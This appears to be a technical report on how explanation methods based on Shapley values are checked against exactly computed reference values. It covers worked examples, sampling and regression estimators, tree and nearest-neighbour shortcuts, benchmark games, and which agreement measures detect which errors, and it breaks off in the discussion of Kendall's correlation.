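# Validating explanation methods by correlation with exact Shapley values

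## Shapley values and the problem of checking an explanation

An attribution method divides the credit for an outcome among the parts of the system that produced it. It may divide a machine-learning model's prediction among the input features, the model's overall accuracy among the training examples, or the reward that a team of software agents collects among the agents. Many of these methods rest on the Shapley value, a rule for sharing the proceeds of joint work that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Computing it exactly takes roughly twice as much work with each part added, so practitioners estimate it instead. A common way to check these estimates is to compute the exact values in cases small enough to allow it and report how strongly the two correlate.

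For a model that turns *d* features into one prediction, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attribution method's output as a vector of *d* numbers, each one a feature's share of the credit or blame. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six existing methods have the same additive form, in which a base value plus all the features' shares approximates the model's output. Suppose a bank's model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 30% and one applicant's at 45%. An attribution might give +20 points to her existing debts and −5 points to her income. The base value of 30% plus these two shares equals 45%.

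The bank can check its risk figures, at least over many applicants, by waiting to see who defaults. It can't check the +20 this way, because no one ever observes a feature's contribution. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gives this as the reason explanations are harder to evaluate than predictions. It is not even obvious whether a true contribution would be a fact about the world or about the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features that are responsible for the outcome in the world from the features that actually influence the model. These can differ. If debts cause defaults but the bank's model has learned to rely on postcode, a good explanation of the model has to include the postcode. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the ground truth for real-world data "fundamentally ill-defined",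 since nobody knows in advance what a trained network relies on.

Explanation methods give conflicting results. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that one prediction can have many competing explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who applied six attribution methods to four tasks and compared how the methods ranked the features of the same prediction. The median rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, was below 0.5.

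One way to work around the missing ground truth is to build data for which the answer seems plain. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* pastes circles, squares and triangles onto crowded picture-book backgrounds that carry no information about the class. A correct explanation should therefore highlight only the shape, assuming the network learned the shape. Another way is to ask people. Lundberg and Lee had online participants divide the credit in very simple stories, such as one about a sickness score that depends on fever and cough, and compared their answers with the output of three methods. This works only when a person can hold the entire model in mind. This report concerns another approach, which is to fix a definition of "contribution" first and then test whether a method computes it. Most researchers use Shapley's definition.

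### Dividing the worth of a team

The definition comes from cooperative game theory. The players are the parts that share the credit, and a coalition is any subset of them, treated as present while the rest are absent. The value function *v* assigns each coalition *S* a number *v*(*S*), called its worth. Researchers have treated features, single neurons in a network, members of an ensemble of models, and data points as players (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2024, *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*). When the players are features, *v*(*S*) is typically the model's prediction with only the features in *S* available, which requires some rule for filling in the others. When the players are agents, *v*(*S*) is the reward the team earns with only the agents in *S* taking part.

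Player *i*'s marginal contribution to a coalition *S* is the worth that *i* adds by joining it, *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*). This amount usually depends on who is already in *S*. For example, a second goalkeeper adds less to a team than the first. For this reason, Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, remark that a player's contribution is "often difficult to define".

Shapley's answer was to average. In Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, he put the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and let each player collect whatever worth it adds to those who came before. The player's value is the expected amount it collects. Grouping the orders by the set *S* of players who precede *i* gives the usual formula for *n* players, where *N* is the set of all of them:

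$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The factorials count orders. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) explains that the members of *S* can arrive before *i* in |*S*|! ways, and the remaining players after *i* in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ways. Dividing the product of these counts by *n*!, the number of all orders, gives a probability.

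The case for averaging over orders is that no other rule has all four of the following properties, which modern accounts call the axioms.

- *Efficiency.* The players' values add up to the worth of the full coalition minus that of the empty one, so the rule hands out the whole gain and no more.
- *Symmetry.* Two players who add the same worth to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same value.
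- *Dummy player.* A player who never changes the worth of any coalition receives zero.
- *Linearity.* If a game is the sum of two games, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the two.

### A game with three players

A small game makes this concrete, and it will serve as the standing example in later sections. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable: either of them alone earns 4, and having both earns no more than having one. Player 3 always adds 1. With the empty coalition worth 0, the value function is

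*v*(1) = 4, *v*(2) = 4, *v*(3) = 1, *v*(12) = 4, *v*(13) = 5, *v*(23) = 5, *v*(123) = 5.

Three players can arrive in six orders. In the order 1, 2, 3, player 1 arrives first and adds 4. Player 2 then adds nothing, leaving the worth at 4, and player 3 adds 1, raising it to 5. The same calculation gives each player's contribution in the other five orders.

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
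|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The Shapley values are (2, 2, 1). The formula gives the same result without listing the orders in which players can join. For player 1, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining player 2 alone, 1/6 for joining player 3 alone and 1/3 for joining both. Player 1's value is therefore 4/3 + 0 + 4/6 + 0 = 2.

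The axioms alone also give (2, 2, 1). The game is the sum of two parts. In the first, a coalition earns 4 if it contains player 1 or player 2, and in the second, it earns 1 if it contains player 3. In the first part, player 3 is a dummy and gets 0, while players 1 and 2 are symmetric and must split the 4 equally, getting 2 each. In the second part, players 1 and 2 are dummies and player 3 gets 1. By linearity, each player's value in the full game is the sum of their values in the two parts.

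The example also shows that (2, 2, 1) depends on how we define contribution, since other sensible definitions give different answers. Crediting each player with what it earns alone gives (4, 4, 1), which adds up to 9 although the team earned only 5. Crediting each with what the full team would lose without it gives (0, 0, 1), because players 1 and 2 can each replace the other. Shapley was comfortable with such alternatives. In a market with two owners of right-hand gloves, one owner of a left-hand glove and a dollar for each complete pair, his value gives each right-hand owner about 17 cents. He noted that competitive pricing would give them nothing, because right-hand gloves are in oversupply, and he offered his value as a "fair division" alongside the competitive one.

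### What exact computation costs

The three-player game required eight coalition values, counting the empty one. In general each player is either in or out, so *n* players form 2ⁿ coalitions, and Kolpaczki and colleagues note that the players' exact Shapley values depend on the values of all these coalitions. Ten players need 1,024 coalition values, 20 players need 1,048,576, and 30 players need more than a billion. At a millisecond each, computing them takes about 17 minutes for 20 players, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40. An evaluation often takes longer than a millisecond. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a single evaluation of *v* can mean training a model from scratch. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) adds that when the players are agents in a simulator with random elements, each marginal contribution takes many episodes to estimate precisely. Some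 models, such as decision trees, have a structure that allows exact values to be computed faster. For an arbitrary value function the problem is NP-hard, which means that no one knows an algorithm that stays fast as the number of players grows, and most experts doubt that one exists.

The simplest alternative to going through all *n*! orders is to sample them. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* credits the method for general games to Castro and colleagues in 2009. It draws an order at random, starts from the empty coalition, adds the players one at a time and records the worth after each arrival. As Mitchell and colleagues describe it, one such pass takes *n* + 1 evaluations of *v* and yields a marginal contribution for every player. The method averages these contributions over *m* orders. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated runs, and its typical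 error shrinks as 1/√*m*, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. In the three-player game, each sampled order gives player 1 either 4 or 0 with equal probability, so the standard error of player 1's estimate is 2/√*m*, or 0.2 after 100 orders and 0.02 after 10,000. Player 3's estimate is exact from the first order. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) reports a real case with seven players and all 128 coalition values on record, in which the largest error of any player's estimate after 3,000 sampled orders had a median of about 0.0009. Two of the seven players have equal exact values, as do players 1 and 2 in the three-player game, so no number of sampled orders can settle which of the two ranks higher.

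KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets at the same numbers by regression. Imagine replacing the game with a purely additive one, in which each player *i* brings a fixed amount β*ᵢ* to any coalition, and choosing the amounts so that their sums fit the true coalition values as closely as possible. The squared error for a coalition *S* that is neither empty nor full gets the weight

$$\mu(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

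and the amounts must add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅). Lundberg and Lee proved that with this weighting the best-fitting amounts are the Shapley values. The weights favour very small and very large coalitions: with ten players, a coalition of one counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five. With three players all six intermediate coalitions happen to weigh the same, and the best fit is again (2, 2, 1), although the fit itself is poor (it predicts 2 for player 1 alone, who in fact earns 4). Used on all coalitions, the regression saves nothing. KernelSHAP therefore draws coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and fits the regression to the sample. Too small a sample can go badly wrong, since fitting only the coalitions {1} and {3} gives (4, 0, 1). Covert and Lee showed that the estimates converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows, and when they repeated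 the procedure 250 times on one prediction from census data, nearly all of the error was random scatter and hardly any was bias. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, worked out how fast the scatter shrinks and checked the result on a four-player game, where a thousand repetitions at each sample size agreed well with the predicted 1/√*m* rate. Even their smallest sample, however, had 256 draws from only 14 possible coalitions. That is a fair test of the theory, but it is not how anyone would use the method.

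Both approximations improve when each sampled order is paired with its reverse, or each sampled coalition with its complement. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that pairing makes both approximations exact when the players interact at most two at a time, and for sampled orders a single pair is then enough. The three-player game meets this condition because its only interaction is the overlap between players 1 and 2. The order 1, 2, 3 gives (4, 0, 1), its reverse gives (0, 4, 1), and the average is (2, 2, 1).

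### The validation argument

Someone using a fast explanation method on a model with 200 features cannot compute the exact Shapley values to measure the method's error. The usual argument for trusting the method anyway has three steps.

1. Take cases with few enough players, or with a convenient enough structure, for exact Shapley values. These are the reference.
2. Run the method on the same cases and measure how well its estimates agree with the reference, by the size of the errors or by a correlation.
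3. If the agreement is good, rely on the method where exact computation is impossible.

Mitchell and colleagues followed this pattern when they compared ways of choosing orders. For boosted decision trees, they tracked the error against exact values. For convolutional neural networks, which process images, they had no exact values, so they used the variance of the estimates instead. This is a reasonable substitute when the estimator is unbiased, because all of its expected squared error is variance, but a biased estimator can have low variance and still have a large error.

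Researchers have also applied the argument to teams of agents. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (2023), where MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning, proposes a score called Agent Importance, which is the reward the team loses when an agent is missing, averaged over time steps. Over ten independent runs, it compares this score with Shapley values and with the individual reward that the simulator records for each agent. The argument depends more on step 3 here. Sampled orders and KernelSHAP converge to the Shapley value given enough samples, so the comparison only has to establish how many are enough. Agent Importance has no such guarantee. In the three-player game, removing one player at a time from the full team gives (0, 0, 1), and more computation would not bring this closer to the Shapley values, (2, 2, 1).

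The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that the reference values are right. They can be numerically inexact. Covert and Lee, for example, measured KernelSHAP against "true" values that, according to a footnote, came from running a sampling estimator until it converged. Even exactly computed values can be the wrong reference if the value function does not capture what the user wanted to know. An exact Shapley value is exact only for the chosen value function, and Sarpong and Commey insist that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

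The other assumption is that small cases resemble large ones. *Collective eXplainable AI* mentions environments with anything from a few agents to hundreds, and exact values are available only for the smallest of these. This gap is less of a concern for plain sampling of orders, because the error depends on how much the marginal contributions vary, which one can estimate at any size. It is a real danger for methods that exploit some regularity of the game. Suppose a researcher tests a method that averages over a single order and its reverse, using small games like the three-player one. Its estimates match the exact values perfectly. But in a game where three players earn 1 together and any smaller coalition earns nothing, the Shapley values are 1/3 each, while the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse give 1/2 each to players 1 and 3 and nothing to player 2.

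## How exact reference values are computed

Researchers can compute exact Shapley values by evaluating every coalition, by using a model whose structure makes most of those evaluations unnecessary, or by constructing a game or simulated data set for which a formula gives the values. Each approach limits the kinds of cases they can use to test an explanation method.

### Evaluating every coalition

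Enumeration works for any value function. The Python library shapiq, by Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), includes a benchmark of 100 games, most in ten or more versions, for a total of 2,042. For every game with at most 16 players, they evaluated all the coalitions, up to 65,536 per game, and saved the worths to a file, which took about 240 hours of processor time. Anyone testing a new estimator can look up these worths, which helps most with games where computing a single worth requires training a model.

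| What the game divides | Players | Worth of a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 8–14 table columns, 9–16 image regions or 14 words | The model's output |
| A model's overall loss | 8–14 features | Loss averaged over many examples |
| The uncertainty of a prediction | 14 features | Uncertainty given those features |
| The benefit of having each feature | 8–14 features | Test performance of a model trained on them |
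| The performance of an ensemble | 10 models | Test performance of those models together |
| The value of training data | 10–15 data points or groups of points | Test performance of a model trained on them |
| Structure in unlabelled data | 8–14 features | Quality of the clusters, or information shared |
| One prediction of a decision tree or forest | 30 features | The model's output |
| Synthetic payoffs | 15, 30 or 50 | A sum of randomly chosen bonuses |

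These games represent an absent player in different ways. For tabular data, Muschalik and colleagues replace a missing feature with values drawn from the data. They replace missing words with a mask symbol, and missing image regions with either a mask symbol or plain grey, depending on the model. They score estimators by mean squared error, mean absolute error and precision at five, rather than by correlation. Precision at five is the share of the five players an estimator ranks highest that are also in the true top five.

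The number of players whose coalitions can all be enumerated depends on how much computation each evaluation takes. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative study of methods for estimating model-agnostic Shapley value explanations*, limited their simulations to eight features. That leaves 254 coalitions besides the empty and the full one, and their sampling methods averaged about 250 model outputs to find the worth of each, for each of 250 predictions. The resulting 15,875,000 model calls took about 3 seconds for a linear model and 35 minutes for a more flexible one. At the upper end, Aanes (2026), in *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, enumerated all 2,097,152 coalitions of 21 features in about two minutes by computing the worth of each with a linear regression and solving all the regressions together. Beyond about 21 features,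 the problem no longer fit in the computer's 64 gigabytes of memory, and a thousand times as much memory would add only about ten features.

### Models that allow a shortcut

A linear model predicts a constant plus the sum of each feature's value times its weight. Suppose the value function replaces every absent feature with draws from that feature's own distribution, independently of the features that are present. On average, an absent feature then contributes its weight times its mean. When feature *i* joins a coalition, its actual value *xᵢ* takes the place of its mean μ*ᵢ*, so the worth changes by the same amount whoever is already there. Averaging over orders changes nothing, and the Shapley value is

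$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where β*ᵢ* is the weight.

The bank from the previous section could have used such a model to predict risk in percent as 20 + 2 × debts − 0.5 × income, with both amounts in thousands. If the average applicant has debts of 15 and an income of 40, the average prediction is 20 + 30 − 20 = 30. An applicant with debts of 25 and an income of 50 gets a prediction of 20 + 50 − 25 = 45. The Shapley value of her debts is 2 × (25 − 15) = +20 and that of her income is −0.5 × (50 − 40) = −5, which add up to the 15 points above the average. The calculation takes one subtraction and one multiplication per feature, so it is practical even for a model with 10,000 features.

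Games in which the players' effects multiply can also have cheap exact values. Wei and Wei (2025), in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors*, cite an example where the three players have the numbers 2, 4 and 6, and a coalition is worth the product of its members' numbers minus 1. The full team is worth 47 and the Shapley values are 10, 17 and 20. To see where the 10 comes from, give every player a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. If player 1 arrives at time *t*, each of the others is already there with probability *t*. On average player 2 has then multiplied the product by 1 + 3*t*, and player 3 by 1 + 5*t*. Player 1 doubles whatever the product is, and so adds

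$$\int_0^1 (1+3t)(1+5t)\,dt = 1 + 4 + 5 = 10$$

on average. With *n* players the integrand is a polynomial of degree *n* − 1, for which standard numerical integration is exact apart from rounding. By Wei and Wei's count, a straightforward exact method needs about 3*n*² operations for all the players together. For 100 players that is 30,000 operations, where enumeration would need about 10³⁰ coalition values.

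This helps to explain why decision trees are tractable. A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds the prediction. The best-known exact algorithm for trees is TreeSHAP, by Lundberg and colleagues. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, describe how it computes the worth of a coalition. When a question is about a feature in the coalition, the algorithm follows the branch that fits the case, and when the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it.

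Suppose the bank's tree was built from 100 applicants. It first separates 60 with low debts, whose predicted risk is 10%, from 40 with high debts. It then divides those 40 by income, predicting 50% for the 30 with low incomes and 20% for the 10 with high incomes. For an applicant with high debts and a low income, the worths are

*v*(∅) = 23, *v*(debts) = 42.5, *v*(income) = 26, *v*(both) = 50.

Averaging over the two orders gives 21.75 points to her debts and 5.25 to her income. In a larger tree, each leaf contributes its prediction times a product with one factor per feature on the path to it. The factor is the branch share if the feature is absent, and 1 or 0 if it is present. Each leaf therefore defines a small product game whose only players are the features on its path. By linearity, one can solve these games separately and add the results, for a single tree or a forest. The amount of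 computation depends on the number of leaves and the depth of the trees, and hardly at all on the number of features in the data.

The result is exact for one particular value function, which Zhou and colleagues object to because the branch shares don't account for how the absent features depend on the present ones. Suppose only 10 of the 60 applicants with low debts have low incomes. Then 30 of the 40 low-income applicants have high debts, and the average prediction among low-income applicants is 40%, instead of the 26% calculated from the branch shares. Replacing 26% with 40% changes the exact Shapley values to 14.75 for debts and 12.25 for income.

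For training examples as players, the nearest-neighbour classifier is the convenient case. It labels a new case by looking at the *K* training points most similar to it, and the worth of a set of training points is the share of those *K* votes that go to the correct label. Jia and colleagues found an exact recursion, which Wei and Wei restate. Number the *N* training points from the nearest to the farthest, and let *mᵢ* be 1 if point *i* has the correct label and 0 otherwise. The farthest point gets *m_N*/*N*, and each nearer one follows from its neighbour:

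$$\phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

With *K* = 1 and three points whose labels are right, wrong and right, the values are 1/3 for the farthest, 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 for the middle one and −1/6 + 1 = 5/6 for the nearest. They add up to 1 because the full set classifies the case correctly. The middle point has a negative value because it turns a correct classification into a wrong one in one of the six possible orders, when it is added after the farthest point and before the nearest. Sorting the points by distance takes most of the computation, so the method is practical for training sets with many thousands of points. The recursion applies only to this classifier with equally weighted votes, and does not give exact values for the training examples of a neural network.

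### Test cases built around a known answer

Researchers can choose synthetic games whose Shapley values are easy to compute. The synthetic games in the shapiq benchmark are sums of bonuses. Each bonus is a positive or negative amount that a coalition earns if it contains every member of some randomly chosen group. The symmetry and dummy-player axioms imply that the group's members share the amount equally, and linearity implies that each player's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. The three-player game from the previous section has this form, with a bonus of 4 for player 1, 4 for player 2, −4 for having both and 1 for player 3. Player 1's Shapley value is therefore 4 − 2 = 2. The calculation is just as simple for games with 50 players and 150 bonuses, and Muschalik and colleagues use it where enumerating every coalition is infeasible.

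Simulated data also make exact reference values computable when the value function accounts for dependence between features. The worth of a coalition is then the model's average output among cases that share the known feature values, so computing it requires the distribution of the absent features given the present ones. The resulting values are called conditional Shapley values, whereas marginal Shapley values draw the absent features from their own distributions regardless of the present ones. The conditional distribution is unknown for real data, but it has a formula when the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. If the model is also linear, the worth of every coalition can be calculated exactly from that formula.

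The linear bank model shows how much the choice matters. Suppose debts and income follow a Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.5. On average, each extra thousand of debt goes with an extra thousand of income, and each extra thousand of income goes with an extra 250 of debt. Someone with debts of 25 has an expected income of 50, and someone with an income of 50 has expected debts of 17.5. The worths are *v*(∅) = 30, *v*(debts) = 45, *v*(income) = 30 and *v*(both) = 45. The applicant's debts therefore get +15 and her income gets 0, compared with +20 and −5 in the marginal version.

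Zhou and colleagues built their main test this way, with 13 Gaussian features and a linear function that uses ten of them. They defined a coalition's worth as the variance in the function's output that its features explain, so their Shapley values measure a feature's importance over the whole population rather than its share in one prediction. Without correlation, a feature's share is its squared weight divided by the sum of all squared weights, and a feature with a weight of 1.5 gets 10.4%. With correlations of 0.9 inside groups of features, the same feature gets 8.9%. Two features that the function does not use then get 5.5% and 3.7%, because they carry information about features that it does use.

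They also found a way to make the test nonlinear with little extra computation. They replace a feature with a one-to-one transformation of it and adjust the function to undo the transformation. Each coalition then carries the same information as before, so the true values stay the same. This test is harder for estimators that rely on linearity, although the underlying problem is still linear.

A closed-form answer applies to the function that generated the data, which may not be the model being explained. In three of their four scenarios, Zhou and colleagues avoided this mismatch by treating the true function as the model. In the fourth, they trained boosted trees on simulated yes-or-no outcomes but kept the true function's Shapley values as the reference, so part of any measured error may be due to imperfect training. Olsen and colleagues also trained their models on simulated data, but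 computed the reference values for the trained models themselves, using the known feature distribution.

### Exact averages of estimated worths

Shapley's formula is a weighted average over coalitions. Enumeration ensures that no coalition is missing from the average, but the worths that go into it may still be estimates. Suppose the estimated worths of the seven non-empty coalitions in the three-player game have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, as might happen when each worth is an average over a limited number of simulated episodes. Each player's computed value then has a standard deviation of 2/3. Player 3, whose true value is 1, ranks above player 1, whose true value is 2, in about 16% of repetitions.

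For feature attributions, the usual source of error is the background sample, the data points the researcher uses to fill in absent features. Suppose debts in the bank's population have a standard deviation of 5 thousand. The mean debt of 100 background applicants then has a standard error of 0.5 thousand. With a weight of 2, this becomes a typical error of 1 point in the 20 points that the applicant's debts received. Evaluating every coalition doesn't reduce this error, because every coalition's worth is computed from the same 100 applicants. Comparing the exact values with those from a fast method won't reveal the error either if both use the same background sample, because both are then wrong by the same amount.

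The shapiq benchmark is designed so that an estimator under test uses the same stored worths that produced the reference. The benchmark therefore measures only how well the estimator averages over coalitions. For tabular data, some of the stored worths come from a conditional distribution that Muschalik and colleagues fitted with decision trees and sampling, and that they describe as a baseline. An estimator could reproduce the reference perfectly for these games even if the stored worths were wrong.

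Olsen and colleagues instead averaged over all the coalitions of eight features, so that differences between methods came only from the estimated worths. The features were Gaussian, with correlations between neighbouring features of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. They computed the "true" worths by drawing the absent features from the known conditional distribution, and gave 10,000 draws as an example of a sufficient number. With that many draws, the error is at most about 1% of the standard deviation of the model's output among cases that share the known values. The methods under test had to estimate the same worths from 1,000 training examples. Some drew the absent features from the training data, either at random or only from similar cases. Some fitted a distribution or trained a generative model and drew from that. Others trained regression models to predict the worths directly, using either one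 model per coalition or one for all of them.

Drawing at random from the training data, which ignores dependence between features, was among the most accurate methods when the features were uncorrelated and often the least accurate when they were highly correlated. Fitting a Gaussian distribution did best in most settings with correlated features, as expected, because the features were Gaussian. Olsen and colleagues repeated the experiments with features from the Burr distribution, which is skewed and has heavy tails. Fitting a Burr distribution was then the most accurate method, and fitting a Gaussian did worse. The regression methods were more accurate when the regression had the same form as the model being explained.

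Zhou and colleagues measure such errors for their shares of explained variance, dividing the sum of the squared errors by the sum of the squared true values. In the linear scenario, ignoring dependence produced an error of 0.001 at zero correlation, 0.005 at a correlation of 0.4 and 0.16 at 0.9. At 0.9, ignoring dependence gave one feature 14.7% when its true share was 8.5%, and gave nothing to another whose true share was 5.5%. Even so, the 13 estimated shares have a Pearson correlation of about 0.78 with the true ones. Drawing from similar cases did badly at every level of correlation, with errors between 0.33 and 0.41, whereas a version of the same approach ranked in the middle of the methods compared in Olsen and colleagues' simplest simulation. One possible reason is that similar cases are harder to find with Zhou and colleagues' 13 features than with Olsen and colleagues' eight. Zhou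 and colleagues were also comparing the approach with their own method, and may have tuned the approach less carefully.

On real data the true worths are unknown, so Olsen and colleagues ranked the methods by a substitute, the average squared difference between the model's prediction *f* and the estimated worth *v̂*(*S*). Its expected value splits into two parts:

$$E\,(f - \hat v)^2 = E\,(v - \hat v)^2 + E\,(f - v)^2$$

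The last term is the same for every method, so a lower total means better worths on average. But the size of that term is unknown, so even the best method in a comparison could be far from the truth. Errors in the worths can also cancel out in Shapley's formula. In the simulations, where both measures were available, they gave similar but not identical rankings of the methods.

"Exact" can also describe only how the regressions are solved. Aanes calls one of the new procedures exact because it solves every regression without approximation, and in the example with 21 features its results differ from those of two approximate procedures by about 10⁻⁷. This agreement shows that the arithmetic is right, but each coalition's worth is still the output of a linear regression fitted to 1,000 data points. A linear form is correct in that example because the features are Gaussian and the model is linear.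 No one knows whether it is also correct in another example, which uses 16 features of life-expectancy data from different countries.

### How typical the exact cases are

Linear models are convenient but make a poor test. With independent replacement, a feature's marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, so an estimator that samples orders is exact after a single order. Removing each feature once from the full set also gives exact values, though this procedure fails in the three-player game. Near-perfect agreement on linear models is therefore little evidence that a method works when features overlap or depend on one another.

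Enumerated games can contain any kind of interaction, but they are small. Of the 100 games in the shapiq benchmark, 16 have more than 16 players, and all of these use synthetic data. To make games on real images small enough to enumerate, Muschalik and colleagues cut each image into at most 16 regions, but a user may want to explain thousands of pixels. Neighbouring pixels are largely interchangeable, unlike whole regions. Similarly, in a game with 15 training points, a single point can turn a useless model into a passable one, whereas in a game with 15,000, hardly any point changes the model noticeably.

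Even at similar sizes, results from one kind of game don't carry over to another. Muschalik and colleagues found that the ranking of estimators varied strongly between domains. KernelSHAP and related regression methods did best at explaining single predictions, while estimators that group coalitions by size did best at valuing data. They attribute this to interactions between players. In the single-prediction games, most of the worth came from single players and small groups, but larger groups mattered more in the data-valuation games, which made the regression methods less accurate. A researcher who validates KernelSHAP on the features of a house-price model therefore learns little about how well it would value that model's training examples.

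Synthetic games fill part of the gap because the researcher controls the number of players and the size of the interacting groups. The benchmark gives bonuses to groups of up to 5, 15 or 25 players in games of 30 or 50, so researchers can see where an estimator begins to fail. But the bonuses are random numbers between −1 and 1, and there is no particular reason to expect a trained model to behave like that. Trees with 30 features are closer to actual use because people explain models of that kind and size, but they provide exact values only for tree models and only under the branch-share value function.

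## What each measure of agreement detects

Besides exact Shapley values, a validation test needs a measure of how closely the estimates match them, and the usual measures detect different errors. An estimate can score a perfect 1 on several of these measures even when every number in it is wrong.

Suppose the bank's new model uses six features and puts one applicant's risk 16.6 points above the average. The exact Shapley values of her features are 10, 5, 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 points. Here are four wrong estimates of them:

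- *Halved*: 5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05
- *Tail reversed*: 10, 5, 1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3
- *Top swapped*: 5, 10, 1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1
- *Shifted* (5 added to each): 15, 10, 6, 5.3, 5.2, 5.1

| Measure | Halved | Tail reversed | Top swapped | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1 |
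| Kendall correlation | 1 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Precision at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Precision at 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | 5.26 | 0.013 | 8.33 | 25 |
| Normalised root mean squared error | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 1.09 |

The reversed tail has a much higher Pearson correlation than the swapped top, but a lower Spearman correlation. A researcher comparing two explanation methods that make these errors could therefore make either one score higher by choosing which correlation to use.

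### Pearson correlation and cosine similarity

Write φ*ᵢ* for the reference value of player *i*, *aᵢ* for the estimate, and a bar for the mean over the *n* players. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(\phi_i - \bar\phi)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\phi_i - \bar\phi)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation equals 1 when the estimates, plotted against the reference values, lie exactly on a rising straight line. The slope and height of the line don't matter, so halving every value or adding 5 to it does not lower the correlation. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes it as a measure of the shape of an attribution profile. *Dynamic Shapley Computation* (2026) calls it a measure of calibration, which overstates what it measures, since the halved estimates are not calibrated. Adding or subtracting a constant can even change the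 sign of some attributions. Subtracting 1 from every reference value gives 9, 4, 0, −0.7, −0.8 and −0.9, so three features that raise the applicant's risk now appear to lower it, but the correlation is still 1.

Large values dominate the calculation. The feature worth 10 accounts for 65% of the reference's sum of squared deviations from the mean, which is 80.2. When an estimate merely rearranges the reference values, as the reversed tail and the swapped top do, the formula simplifies to

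$$r = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\phi_i)^2}{2\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2}$$

The squared errors add up to 0.08 for the reversed tail and 50 for the swapped top. Dividing by 160.4 and subtracting from 1 gives Pearson correlations of 0.9995 and 0.69. Pearson therefore suits a user who cares about the overall pattern, mostly its peaks, such as someone reading a heat map whose colour scale runs from the lowest value to the highest. Shifting or rescaling the values doesn't change how such a map looks.

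Cosine similarity leaves out the subtraction of the means:

$$\cos(a,\phi) = \frac{\sum_i a_i\phi_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \phi_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity also ignores scale, but zero has a fixed meaning, so the shifted estimate's score drops to 0.89. This suits a heat map in which zero is always white, positive values are red and negative values are blue. When all the attributions are positive, a poor estimate can still score fairly high. An estimate that gives each of the six features an equal 2.77 points has a cosine of 0.60 with the reference, even though it contains no information about which features matter.

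### Rank correlations and precision at *k*

The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If there are no ties and *dᵢ* is the number of places by which player *i*'s rank differs between the two lists, it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Reversing the tail moves two features by two places each, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. Swapping the top two features moves each by one place and gives 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. The reversal lowers the correlation more, even though it involves only 0.2 points of risk and the swap involves 5, because the formula uses only ranks. Spearman is also unaffected by any distortion that preserves the order. Squaring all six values, for example, raises the largest feature's share of the total from 60% to 79% but leaves Spearman at 1.

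Kendall's correlation counts pairs of players. With *C* pairs in the same order in both lists and *D* pairs in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

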